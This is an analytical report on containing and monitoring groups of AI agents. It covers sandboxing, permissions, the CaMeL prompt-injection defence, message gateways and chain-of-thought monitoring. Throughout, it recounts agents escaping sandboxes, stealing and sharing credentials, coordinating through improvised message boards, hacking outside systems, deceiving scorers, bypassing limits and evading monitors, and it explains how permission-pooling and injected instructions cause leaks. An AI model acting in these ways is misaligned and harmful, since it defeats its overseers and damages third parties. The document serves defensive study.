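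An agent that finds a flaw and gains control of its own copy affects only that copy, provided the copy has no useful connections to anything else. That is a large improvement on July, when agents that gained control of one store could influence everyone who used it.

The operator can work out which packages a task needs, install them in the sandbox in advance and close the connection, which puts even this software out of the agent's reach. This suits tests that are run many times, such as ExploitGym, better than open-ended programming, where the need for a package may only become clear halfway through. An incomplete set of packages could also do harm, because missing files prompted the first notes in May. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models to confirm beforehand that every task is solvable.

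Wiping the store has a limited effect because agents in the same run can still communicate freely. If the 1,200 agents worked in 12 consecutive runs of 100, wiping between runs would leave 12 × 4,950 = 59,400 pairs able to communicate. OpenAI in effect tried this in early July, and agents had a new board within days. Wiping is most useful for preventing later agents from inheriting messages, stolen credentials and half-finished programs.

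Legitimate teams need to write things that others can read. Docker, which sells container software, recommends in *17,600 Actions* that operators separate read permission from write permission, and that they control every place where data is stored durably. For example, an agent could submit a new package through a separate path, and other agents would receive it only after a check. Agents could still communicate through this channel, but the operator would know where it was.

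For most testing, the best of these arrangements is probably to install the expected packages in advance and give each agent a private read-only copy of the rest. This covers only one service, and storage for datasets, test results and logs has to be examined in the same way.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

In its redesign, OpenAI assumes that agents will sometimes defeat one of its protections. It requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in virtual machines instead of ordinary containers. There are separate network controls at the sandbox and at the cluster, so an agent that gets past the first should still face the second. Further controls are meant to stop an agent, or a service it has taken over, from rewriting its own network limits. OpenAI also says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach.

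With this change, the outbound controls should no longer depend on the package store having no flaws. But OpenAI says its aim for supporting services is to prevent a route around the security boundary, and a service could meet that aim while still letting the agents that use it leave notes for one another. Whether the redesign prevents a third message board depends on whether OpenAI gives agents separate copies of these services, which the phrase "isolating, restricting or replacing" leaves unclear.

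High-risk agents will also keep some access to cached internet content where they need it for their work. After May's events, that cache deserves as much scrutiny as the package store. Much of the redesign was still under way when OpenAI described it in August. The DNS incident happened in September, and it is unclear whether the agent involved was already in one of the new sandboxes.

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April, before it knew of any of these incidents. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, and retired some shared internal services. The last change is the most relevant to collaboration, though Anthropic presents it as general security work.

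These changes did not cover tests that other organisations ran on Anthropic's behalf. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, Claude models gained access to real companies' systems from one such test environment. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setting had connected the environment to the open internet, so the models did not have to bypass any barrier to get online. Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

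Its new practices for cyber tests call for a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection leads to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Testers should verify the settings before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic has moved its own high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and uses unreleased models to look for weaknesses in it.

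In October Anthropic went further and restricted live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the limits will remain until Anthropic can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic had found models misusing real websites in tests unrelated to hacking. In one, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's scientific tool, found a flaw in a script and ran commands on the university's server to finish its calculations. Several models had also used link shorteners to get around a limit on the length of web addresses that Anthropic had imposed to block unwanted actions.

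One reason to prefer blocking to monitoring is speed. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a false tip about a homicide that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police on July 18. The police marked it as spam, and Anthropic did not discover it until September 28. Anthropic has since built tools that detect and block such actions, and The Tribune reports that they stopped all the known cases. This is a modest test because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

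Because of the restriction, Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, and an offline copy of the web is a poor substitute for live sites when testing how an agent behaves. OpenAI's agents met on public wikis during testing, and the restriction should prevent Anthropic's from doing the same. It doesn't cover services inside Anthropic's network or the agents that its customers run.

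Governments have started to give similar advice. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, covers tests where agents can run code or use credentials and networks, or where developers have reduced a model's safeguards. It advises testers to work out in advance how agents could misuse their access, to limit permissions, and to rehearse emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. These are sensible precautions against an agent escaping the test environment, but none of the guidance's four key actions mentions communication between agents. The guidance also excludes production environments, where agents do their everyday work and have the most reasons to be connected.

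### Is sandboxing enough?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, observes that OpenAI's agents had separate sandboxes and still left instructions that changed what other agents did (quoted in Willison, 2026). He then asks readers to imagine the same thing outside the laboratory, with email, Slack or shared documents in place of the package store and people's personal assistants in place of the test agents. That setup, he writes, has "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs".

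A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Among agents, it would be a piece of text that an agent reads in an email, mistakes for an instruction and sends on to other agents. It could spread without any agent breaking out of its sandbox, because reading and sending email is the agent's job. Green cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on such instructions, but adds that nobody has seen a worm of this type in the wild.

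If each affected agent sends the worm's text to c others, and a fraction p of them obey it and pass it on, the worm keeps growing only while c × p is greater than 1. Anthropic reports that in one standard test, hidden instructions succeed against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. At that rate, each affected agent would have to reach more than 1,000 others for the worm to keep growing. After 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses, the success rate is 5–6%, and reaching around 20 others would be enough. These are rough estimates, because the test measures whether a model obeys the instructions, not whether it passes them on.

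They may also understate the risk. Hidden instructions come from an attacker, and developers train models to resist them. The agents on OpenAI's message board, by contrast, read notes from other agents with similar problems, and most of the board's established users joined the attack. Isolation works by reducing c. It can reduce c drastically in a laboratory, but an assistant that is not allowed to read messages from other people's assistants is much less useful.

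Defenders of sandboxing can argue that OpenAI's experience is a poor test of it, because the agents shared a writable store and a credential, and staff let the run continue after an alert. Green himself criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the store without fixing a weakness in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. Engineers know how to avoid all these mistakes. Anthropic also searched for escapes from its own sandboxes and found none, so it is too early to conclude that well-built sandboxes fail.

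The sceptics' best answer is that operators have to keep avoiding mistakes while thousands of persistent agents look for any they make. After OpenAI's repairs in early July, agents found another flaw after only about a day of testing. Operators can't list such flaws in advance, and every service that makes agents more useful may add some.

The defenders have the better case for tests that need no live connections. Separate virtual machines and private copies of services remove the channels that OpenAI's agents used, and the slow channels that remain would probably not support an attack like July's. But Green's argument is stronger for agents that work with other people's data and messages, because the operator intends to keep the dangerous channel open.

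The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, points out that sandboxing determines only whether an agent can reach a resource, not what it is authorized to do there. CoSAI gives the example of an agent whose permissions specified which part of a gym's booking system it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. The agent stayed within its network limits, so no sandbox would have protected the other customers.

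## Can permissions limit what agents achieve together?

A request to change a gym booking involves two separate checks. Authentication establishes who is calling, for example by checking a password or digital key. Authorisation determines whether that caller may do what it asks. The gym's problem was authorisation, so a stronger password would not have helped.

Under the rule of least privilege, the gym's agent would get permission to change one customer's bookings and nothing else. The operator could also issue a credential that expires after a few minutes or hours, which limits the use of a stolen copy. For riskier actions, a person or a program could approve each tool call before it runs. These measures are good practice for a single agent but weaker against a group, because the operator usually checks each agent separately, while the agents can combine their permissions.

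### One credential for many agents

The shared credential that let OpenAI's agents write to the package store also makes a message board hard to investigate. If a thousand agents use the same credential, the store's log records them all as the same user. The operator then has to work out which agent left a note from other evidence, such as network addresses and the agents' transcripts.

A shared credential also prevents the operator from cutting off only the agent that misbehaves. The operator must either cancel the credential for all thousand agents, including 999 that may be doing useful work, or let the misbehaving agent continue. With separate credentials, the operator could cancel just one.

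Separate credentials still leave gaps. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents obtained an administrator credential for the store at 20:15 UTC on June 26 and had created two administrator accounts by 20:37. Cancelling the credential alone would have left both accounts open. After OpenAI rebuilt the store without the shared credential, agents obtained anonymous credentials from it that were valid for a year. Anonymous credentials are no better than shared ones for tracing who used them, and a test run doesn't need a credential that lasts a year.

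It would be better to give each run its own credential, which expires when the run ends and works only from that run's sandbox. The sandbox restriction matters because agents can pass credentials to one another. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of identity and permissions in groups of agents, lists as a threat the theft and reuse of bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them. The 14 Hugging Face credentials that one agent posted in July were of this kind. If they had expired within an hour of being issued, they would probably have been useless by the time an agent found them.

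However, an agent can still use its own properly restricted credential to do what another agent asks.

### Two harmless permissions

Suppose agent A can read a confidential file but has no network access, and agent B has network access but cannot read the file. Each would pass if audited separately. However, both can use the same folder because they are preparing a report together. A can copy the file's contents into that folder, and B can then send the copy to an address outside the company. They can leak the file this way without exceeding their permissions or sharing any credentials.

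To catch this, the operator has to assess agents that can communicate by their combined permissions. If P(A) and P(B) are the two agents' permissions, then

Suppose agent A is permitted to read a file and use a folder, and agent B is permitted to use the same folder and send data outside. Together they hold all three permissions, although neither agent alone is permitted to both read the file and send data outside.

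Together, agents A and B have all the permissions a leak requires, even if both happen to behave well in a trial. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an evaluation should examine which unauthorised effects remain possible as well as what the agents did.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) extends the rule to larger groups. It defines an agent's reach as its own permissions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats every messaging link as two-way, because an agent that only takes orders still sends back results. If 1,200 agents share one writable store, each has the reach of the whole group, so a permission carelessly granted to one agent extends to them all.

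Taken strictly, the rule would flag almost any company whose agents work together, so Parisel also scores how far apart two resources are:

score = F / 2^(2D + 1).

D is the depth of the smallest unit in the company's structure that contains both resources, and F rises from 1 to 2 with the resources' sensitivity. Resources that share only the whole company (D = 0) score between 0.5 and 1, while resources in the same department (D = 1) score between 0.125 and 0.25. A link between two agents gets the highest score among the relevant pairs of resources, and the operator ignores links that score below a chosen threshold.

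This scoring is weaker when agents share a folder, because the formula compares only what A can write with what B can read. It leaves out A's right to read the confidential file, so the link could fall below the threshold. For agents that message each other directly, the formula includes all their permissions, so an operator would be safer treating a shared folder as a messaging link.

Even then, Parisel describes an agent's reach only as possible exposure, and doesn't claim that every link lets one agent command another. If A could read the folder but write nothing that B can see, B could ask for the file but A would have no ordinary way to answer. The calculation can also go out of date during a run, as it would have whenever OpenAI's agents found new credentials.

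Agents can combine information as well as permissions. In an example from *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), one agent contributes the digits 12, another contributes 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234. Neither fragment needs protection alone. The paper proposes basing permission on the complete code, its intended use, its destination and the agent acting.

### Keeping the permissions apart

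Separation of duties guards against the abuse of power by requiring at least two parties for a sensitive action, as when one bank employee requests a payment and another approves it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a study of coding agents, traces the idea to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, who compared it to a lock that needs two keys.

Releasing the confidential file already required two agents, each holding one key, and both used their keys. Separation of duties works only if the second party has an independent reason to refuse. Another copy of the same model may not have one, as the number of agents that joined the July attack suggests.

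*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured how three coding agents divide authority. It listed 599 security-relevant outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, and identified the smallest group that could bring about each one. In the default mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the agent could achieve 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with a person's approval. The figures were the same in an automatic mode, but a second AI model gave the approval. With full access, the agent could achieve all 599 alone.

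The two approval modes get the same score because the method counts participants without measuring their independence. If the reviewing model is as easy to persuade as the agent it reviews, the automatic mode's score is too high. Adding agents does not necessarily add separation either, because the subagents that Codex starts can have the same authority as the agent that started them.

Labels that follow data protect the confidential file more directly. The file carries a staff-only label, and software copies the label whenever the contents move. When B tries to send the copy outside, the software that controls outgoing data checks the label and blocks the transfer. This doesn't depend on detecting that A and B cooperated, because the rule applies to the data.

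The drawback is that the software can't easily identify which parts of a model's writing depend on the file. To be safe, it has to label everything A writes after reading the file, so harmless work is soon marked confidential too. Labels also fail wherever data moves without them. If A had spelled out the file's contents in folder names, as OpenAI's agents did with their messages, a system that labelled only files would have missed the leak.

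A third option is to grant each permission for one task and withdraw it afterwards. A could read the file only while summarising it, and B could use the network only while downloading something. This shortens the time the agents jointly hold a dangerous combination of permissions. But withdrawing A's permission does not remove the copy A left in the folder, so the operator also has to delete or label what each task leaves behind.

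Withdrawing a permission prevents an outcome only if the agent has no other way to achieve it. Chen and colleagues found that the planning mode of OpenCode, another coding agent, blocks the ordinary tool for editing files but leaves the command line available, so the agent could achieve the same 537 outcomes as in normal mode. The planning mode of Google's Gemini CLI removes the command line, and it reduced the number of achievable outcomes from 552 to 76.

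Of these options, labels are the best protection for the confidential file, because they still work when both agents try to release it. Task permissions can reduce how often the labels have to block an action. Separation of duties is worth the delay for rare, irreversible actions, provided the second party is a person or a fixed program.

### How CaMeL separates a proposal from a decision

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, puts labels and fixed rules around an AI agent to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose a user asks the agent to email the quarterly figures to Bob, whose address is in an old message.

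1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program: find the message, extract the address, open the figures and send them. It does not see the contents of the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the message to a second model that has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the planning model.
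4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in advance examines the tool, the values and their labels. It then permits or refuses the call.

If Bob's message contains hidden instructions, the second model may return the attacker's address instead. The program still tries to send only one email, because the instructions never reached the planning model. The policy can block that email because the attacker is not among the people allowed to read the figures. The models only propose the call, and fixed code checks it against the policy before it runs.

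This is very effective against the attacks in standard tests, but it makes the agent less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports an adapted run of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

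Much of CaMeL's protection depends on its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL blocked every attack with policies on, but could complete far fewer tasks. With policies off, 138 of 141 attempts in one category of attack succeeded against an agent running the MiMo-v2.5 model. Some attacks also succeeded when the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly, because separating the plan from the data helps little when the plan is to follow instructions in the data.

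CaMeL's designers built it for one agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* what can go wrong with several. They set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies on individual tool calls. One agent coordinated the work, one searched a database of job applicants, and one sent notifications. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack.

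The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and planned an extra email to the outsider. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the untrusted text became a trusted instruction as it passed between them.

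Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that every hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one source of untrusted data has this weakness, in that some user request will let the data change an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can pass on what their tools return, which most useful agents can do.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each request between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter refuses to put anything from a tool into the instructions, and the labels travel with the data. They tested it against 949 attack attempts for each model and arrangement, again without policies on individual calls:

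| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Running CaMeL in each agent already stopped nearly all the attacks, and every one that remained had crossed from one agent to another in the way described. The results for the two newest models are less informative because these attacks rarely worked on them anyway. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may be due to weak attacks in the test.

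In a separate test of industrial tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. The two strongest models lost less, 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. This would severely hamper an agent looking for weaknesses in unfamiliar software, since each step depends on what the last one revealed.

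Multi-CaMeL covers only hierarchies, in which every agent takes requests from one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave open how to protect agents that communicate as equals or through shared storage. OpenAI's agents communicated in both ways.

CaMeL also fits the July incident poorly, because it is designed to stop attacks through text an outsider has planted, whereas OpenAI's agents broke the rules to get a better score. A planning model with that aim could write the intrusion into its program, and separating instructions from data would not stop it. CaMeL's policies might stop it, since Nikolaou and colleagues note that such policies can block some unsafe calls even when the plan is corrupt. CaMeL would therefore rely mainly on its policies against disobedient agents, but those policies also made it much less useful in the LLMbda tests.

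### Reviewing one tool call at a time

An operator can have a person or another model review an agent's tool calls without changing the agent's design. However, calls that are harmless individually can add up to a harmful result. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a single agent that shared calendar information. Each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but the user had agreed to only a limited total. An agent running the Qwen3-30B model exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each call with the agent's stated purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented all the failures and blocked none of the harmless runs.

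When several agents work together, a limit has to apply to their combined total. If ten agents may each send ten records outside the company, together they can release a hundred. To enforce a shared limit, the guard must either identify which agents are working together or count the records sent by all agents.

Some leaks involve no violation that could be counted. Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant that may tell people when its user is free but not why the user is busy. It could offer ten o'clock if a busy period is an ordinary meeting and eleven o'clock if it is a confidential interview. Both offers are true and permitted, but anyone who knows the pattern, including a second agent, can read the eleven o'clock offer as a signal that the user has an interview.

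An assistant breaks the relevant rule, and so leaks information, if two runs with the same task and the same permitted information produce different disclosures. Pandey and colleagues prove that any reviewer who sees one run at a time, however capable, must either miss every such leak or raise false alarms about innocent assistants, because detecting a leak requires comparing two runs. They then asked nine language models to review such a leak one call at a time, 30 times each, and eight never blocked it. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time and the other flagged it 17 times out of 30.

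OpenAI offers a feature in Codex called auto-review. Before the agent makes a tool call that needs elevated permissions, a second model examines the call and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. OpenAI didn't use auto-review in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It later ran the reviewer on records of some of the agents involved, and reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

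This is a preliminary, retrospective test by the company that makes the reviewer. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of records or the false positive rate. The test also can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. These agents were extremely persistent, and one dangerous call that gets through may be enough.

Still, the finding is encouraging about the break-in, which involved many plainly dangerous actions. It is weaker evidence about collaboration, because the agents needed no elevated permissions to post to the July board, so their messages might never have reached the reviewer.

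### Agents with different owners

All these methods are harder to apply when A belongs to one company and B to another. Neither company can calculate the combined permissions without knowing what the other has allowed, and companies have good reasons to keep that private. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or the agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. One organisation can impose controls on every agent only in the first situation.

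Signed identities help each company know whose agent it is dealing with. An agent signs its messages with a secret key, and the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way.

The recipient also needs to know on whose behalf the agent is acting. Delegated authority is permission that a person gives to one agent and that this agent may pass to another. *Delegation Without Trust* recommends that every step in the chain be cryptographically traceable to a human's grant. A sensible chain can also only shrink:

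user's permissions ⊇ first agent's permissions ⊇ second agent's permissions.

An agent with permission to read invoices could then let another agent read them, but could not let it pay them.

Two common protocols can carry such requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents exchange tasks and results. A protocol can specify how programs prove their identity and present their permissions, but a correctly signed request may still be harmful. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* warns that even a tool description retrieved through MCP can compete with the operator's instructions.

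*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a legitimate agent sends a harmful request. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without saying that the user had authorised only reading. The finance agent calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service makes the payment. The service identified its caller correctly but had no information showing that the request came from a stranger's email.

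Security researchers call the finance agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee is who they claim to be but isn't allowed to see the salaries, while the agent is. The agent should use the employee's permissions for that request instead of its own.

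Norman Hardy, who described the confused deputy in 1988, proposed that a request should carry the permission needed to fulfil it. In the invoice case, the original agent could have passed on only permission to read, so the finance agent could not have paid anyone. This would stop many confused deputies, including those that another agent has deliberately misled.

But it would not have helped if the user had asked the agent to pay the invoices and one of them was fake, because every signature would have been valid and every agent would have stayed within its permissions. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports an experiment with competing agents in which a monitor of delegated permissions similarly missed harm because it passed through an action that the agent was authorised to take. Some agents on OpenAI's July board also signed their messages, which helped the others confirm who had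 written them and made it easier to coordinate an attack.

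## Can the messages between agents be restricted and read?

A signature shows who sent a message, but the operator also needs to know what the sender is requesting. The operator can find out by routing all messages between agents through a gateway, a program that checks each message and then forwards or blocks it.

Suppose the coding agent that writes tests for the phone app discovers that the payment page rounds prices wrongly. It wants to tell the agent that is repairing the page. With a gateway, the message takes this route:

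1. The first agent submits the message to the gateway. Its sandbox offers no other way to contact the second agent.
2. The gateway checks the agent's credential and whether the operator allows these two agents to communicate.
3. It records the sender, the recipient, the time and the full text in a log that neither agent can change.
4. It checks the contents. Fixed rules can look for passwords or programs, and an AI model can judge whether the request fits both agents' tasks.
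5. It delivers the message, rejects it, or holds it until a person decides.

Bar Mazuz, a former Israeli military security researcher, and his team have built a similar system, according to The Next Web's *Why the next AI safety problem is the conversation between models*. Each agent works in a virtual machine with one narrow exit, where another agent inspects outgoing messages for instructions, hidden content and anything else that shouldn't leave. The article gives Mazuz's account of the design but no test results. Because the inspecting agent has to read messages that may contain instructions aimed at it, it would be safer to give it no tools and let ordinary software act on its verdict, much as CaMeL does with the model that reads untrusted text.

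The gateway is also a shared service that every agent can reach, as OpenAI's package store was. An agent that took control of it could read every message and forge new ones, so the log belongs on a separate system.

A gateway controls only the messages that agents send through it. A gateway inside OpenAI's approved collaboration tool would have recorded nothing from the July message board. An operator therefore has to close the other routes first, for example by giving agents separate copies of shared services.

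### Before delivery or afterwards

The July board received over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly ten a minute. Software could check that many before delivery, since at two seconds each the checks would take about 39 hours of processing. A person who spent one minute on each would need almost 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks.

Checking messages before delivery can keep a discovery from spreading to other agents, but it delays legitimate work. Reviewing them later avoids the delay and can cover a whole conversation, but by then the recipient has already read the messages.

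According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on July 11 and posted credentials to the board at 05:04. A rule for detecting credentials might have held back that post. A reviewer who read it half an hour later would have been too late to stop other agents from seeing it, but would still have had more than ten hours before an agent first ran commands on a Hugging Face server.

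An operator can use quick, fixed rules to hold messages that contain credentials or programs, and a slower model to review complete conversations afterwards. The later review matters because messages that look harmless separately can together form a harmful plan, just as tool calls can.

### Fixed forms instead of free text

The operator can also restrict what agents write. In a structured handoff, an agent fills in a form whose fields the operator chose in advance. Reid and colleagues give the example of an insurance agent that passes on a claim number, a policy number, a date, an amount and a list of documents. The gateway can reject any message that doesn't fit the form.

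Reid and colleagues recommend forms mainly for reliability. In one of their examples, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot sends the booking agent a plain-text request that omits the departure city. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the departure field would be empty, so the booking agent would ask for the city. Reid and colleagues also cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. But this evidence is about accidents, and agents trying to get around a rule may behave differently.

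The advantage for security is that a form limits how much information a message can carry. If an agent can only choose among eight fixed messages, such as "task finished" or "file missing", one choice carries at most log₂(8) = 3 bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each field that the agent can fill in raises the limit:

| What the agent may send | Most that one message can carry | Work it could support |
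|---|---|---|
| One of eight fixed forms | 3 bits | Reporting progress |
| One of eight forms and any date in a year | 11.5 bits | Agreeing a deadline |
| One of eight forms and any eight-digit number | 29.6 bits | Passing on an insurance claim |
| 1,000 characters of free text, from a set of 64 characters | 6,000 bits | Explaining a fault in a program |

Ordinary English carries much less information than the maximum in the last row because many of its letters are predictable, but it still carries far more than a form.

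These limits apply to each message, and agents can send many. If each of the 70,000 items on the July board had been a choice among eight forms, together they could have carried 210,000 bits, or about 26 kilobytes, which is enough for a short program. The agents would first have had to use the same eight forms to agree on a code, which would be difficult, but an operator should still limit how often they can send.

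The gateway can also check the fields against its own records. An eight-digit claim number carries up to 26.6 bits if the gateway accepts any number. If it accepts only the numbers of the company's 500 open claims, the limit falls to about 9 bits.

Reid and colleagues also suggest that agents handle placeholders instead of sensitive data. An agent would write a code in place of a customer's date of birth, and separate software would insert the real date only if the recipient was allowed to have it. The agent could not leak the date because it would never receive it.

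Eight fixed forms would not be enough for the two coding agents, because the first has to explain which prices are wrong and how to reproduce the error. An agent that finds an unfamiliar weakness also cannot select it from a list written before the weakness was known. Forms would also have prevented the written explanations and truces that helped Anthropic's rival coding agents stop sabotaging one another. A comment field would allow all of this, but it would bring back free text and most of the risk.

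Forms therefore suit repetitive work such as claims and bookings. In software development and research, agents need to explain things that nobody anticipated, so the gateway has to read free text.

### Messages between companies

When agents belong to different companies, someone has to decide what forms their messages may take and who may read them. Reid and colleagues propose a two-layer framework for companies willing to share rules. In the first layer, the companies sign an agreement about how their agents will behave and how to settle disputes. In the second, shared infrastructure enforces the parts of the agreement that software can check. It can reject messages that are not in the agreed forms, confine agents to monitored channels, and label data with its origin so that investigators can trace a harmful instruction to its source.

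The message format and the agreed definitions are both necessary because a message can fit the format and still be misunderstood. One company might use "deadline" for the day a supplier ships its goods and another for the day they arrive. Software would accept either date, so the agreement has to define the word.

In the framework, each company also signs a log of what its own agents did, and a shared system makes later changes to the log detectable. The signature commits the company to its account of events but doesn't prove the account is true.

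On the open internet, no one can require strangers to join such a scheme. A company can tell its agents to communicate only through trusted channels, but it then gives up whatever they could have done with agents outside those channels.

Recording messages may also become less useful over time. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may drift from ordinary language towards more efficient shorthand that people can't read, even if they aren't trying to hide anything. They suggest requiring a readable explanation with each message, but acknowledge that the explanation might not match the agent's reasoning.

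### What an agent's reasoning adds

The first note on OpenAI's message board asked for a missing file and contained little that would make a gateway block it. Chain-of-thought monitoring could show why the sender wanted the file and what the recipient decided to do after reading the note. It can also expose channels that the gateway doesn't cover, because an agent may reason about leaving a note before it does so. After the attack, OpenAI searched its agents' recorded reasoning and discovered the channels they had improvised in training.

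The agents were often frank in their reasoning. OpenAI describes them as "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the automated scorer. According to OpenAI's published timeline, when one agent confirmed that the 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials worked, its reasoning included the words "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!"

The same searches showed that, during one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't, rose sharply. A simple count of messages would have missed this change, so a monitor has to judge how serious each exchange is.

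Before July, OpenAI used this kind of monitoring mainly on agents that wrote code for its own staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every case in which a model has tools. The monitors examine reasoning, tool calls and sequences of actions for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI made monitoring compulsory whenever its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, uses tools, although this requires some extra computing.

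OpenAI claims that its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, which is encouraging if true. It doesn't say when the alert would have come. If OpenAI is counting back from the first leak of Hugging Face's secrets, the alert would have come before any agent found the 14 credentials, which happened 19 hours before that leak.

But the company that built the monitor made this claim after the attack, when it already knew what the attack looked like. Its description of the system also gives no false positive rate, so the alert might have been one of many that day. An alert also might not have stopped the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings before the attack.

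AI models may also misunderstand what they read. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said the AI-written analysis of the agents' records was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. But reconstructing a week of activity by hundreds of agents is harder than noticing that one of them is discussing stolen credentials, so Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) goes a little too far in concluding that chain-of-thought monitoring may not be a particularly effective defence. Greenblatt's experience is still a good reason to have people check the monitor's judgements, including a sample of the cases it did not flag.

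### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

Agents can communicate through channels that aren't monitored, and capable agents can sometimes evade monitoring on the channels that are. OpenAI's results for Astra suggest that evasion is becoming a bigger problem.

OpenAI tested the monitorability of its Astra model. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's safety documentation to explain the term, which means how far a model's reasoning contains information that would reveal its misbehaviour. Some tests gave Astra an incentive to evade the monitor, and others did not. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as finding a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra also scored significantly below GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output.

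This limits what OpenAI's claim about July shows about Astra, which took no part in that attack. The attack involved the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reasoning reveals more than Astra's. A monitor that would have caught the July agents might miss similar behaviour by Astra.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so, and that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, and thinks the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

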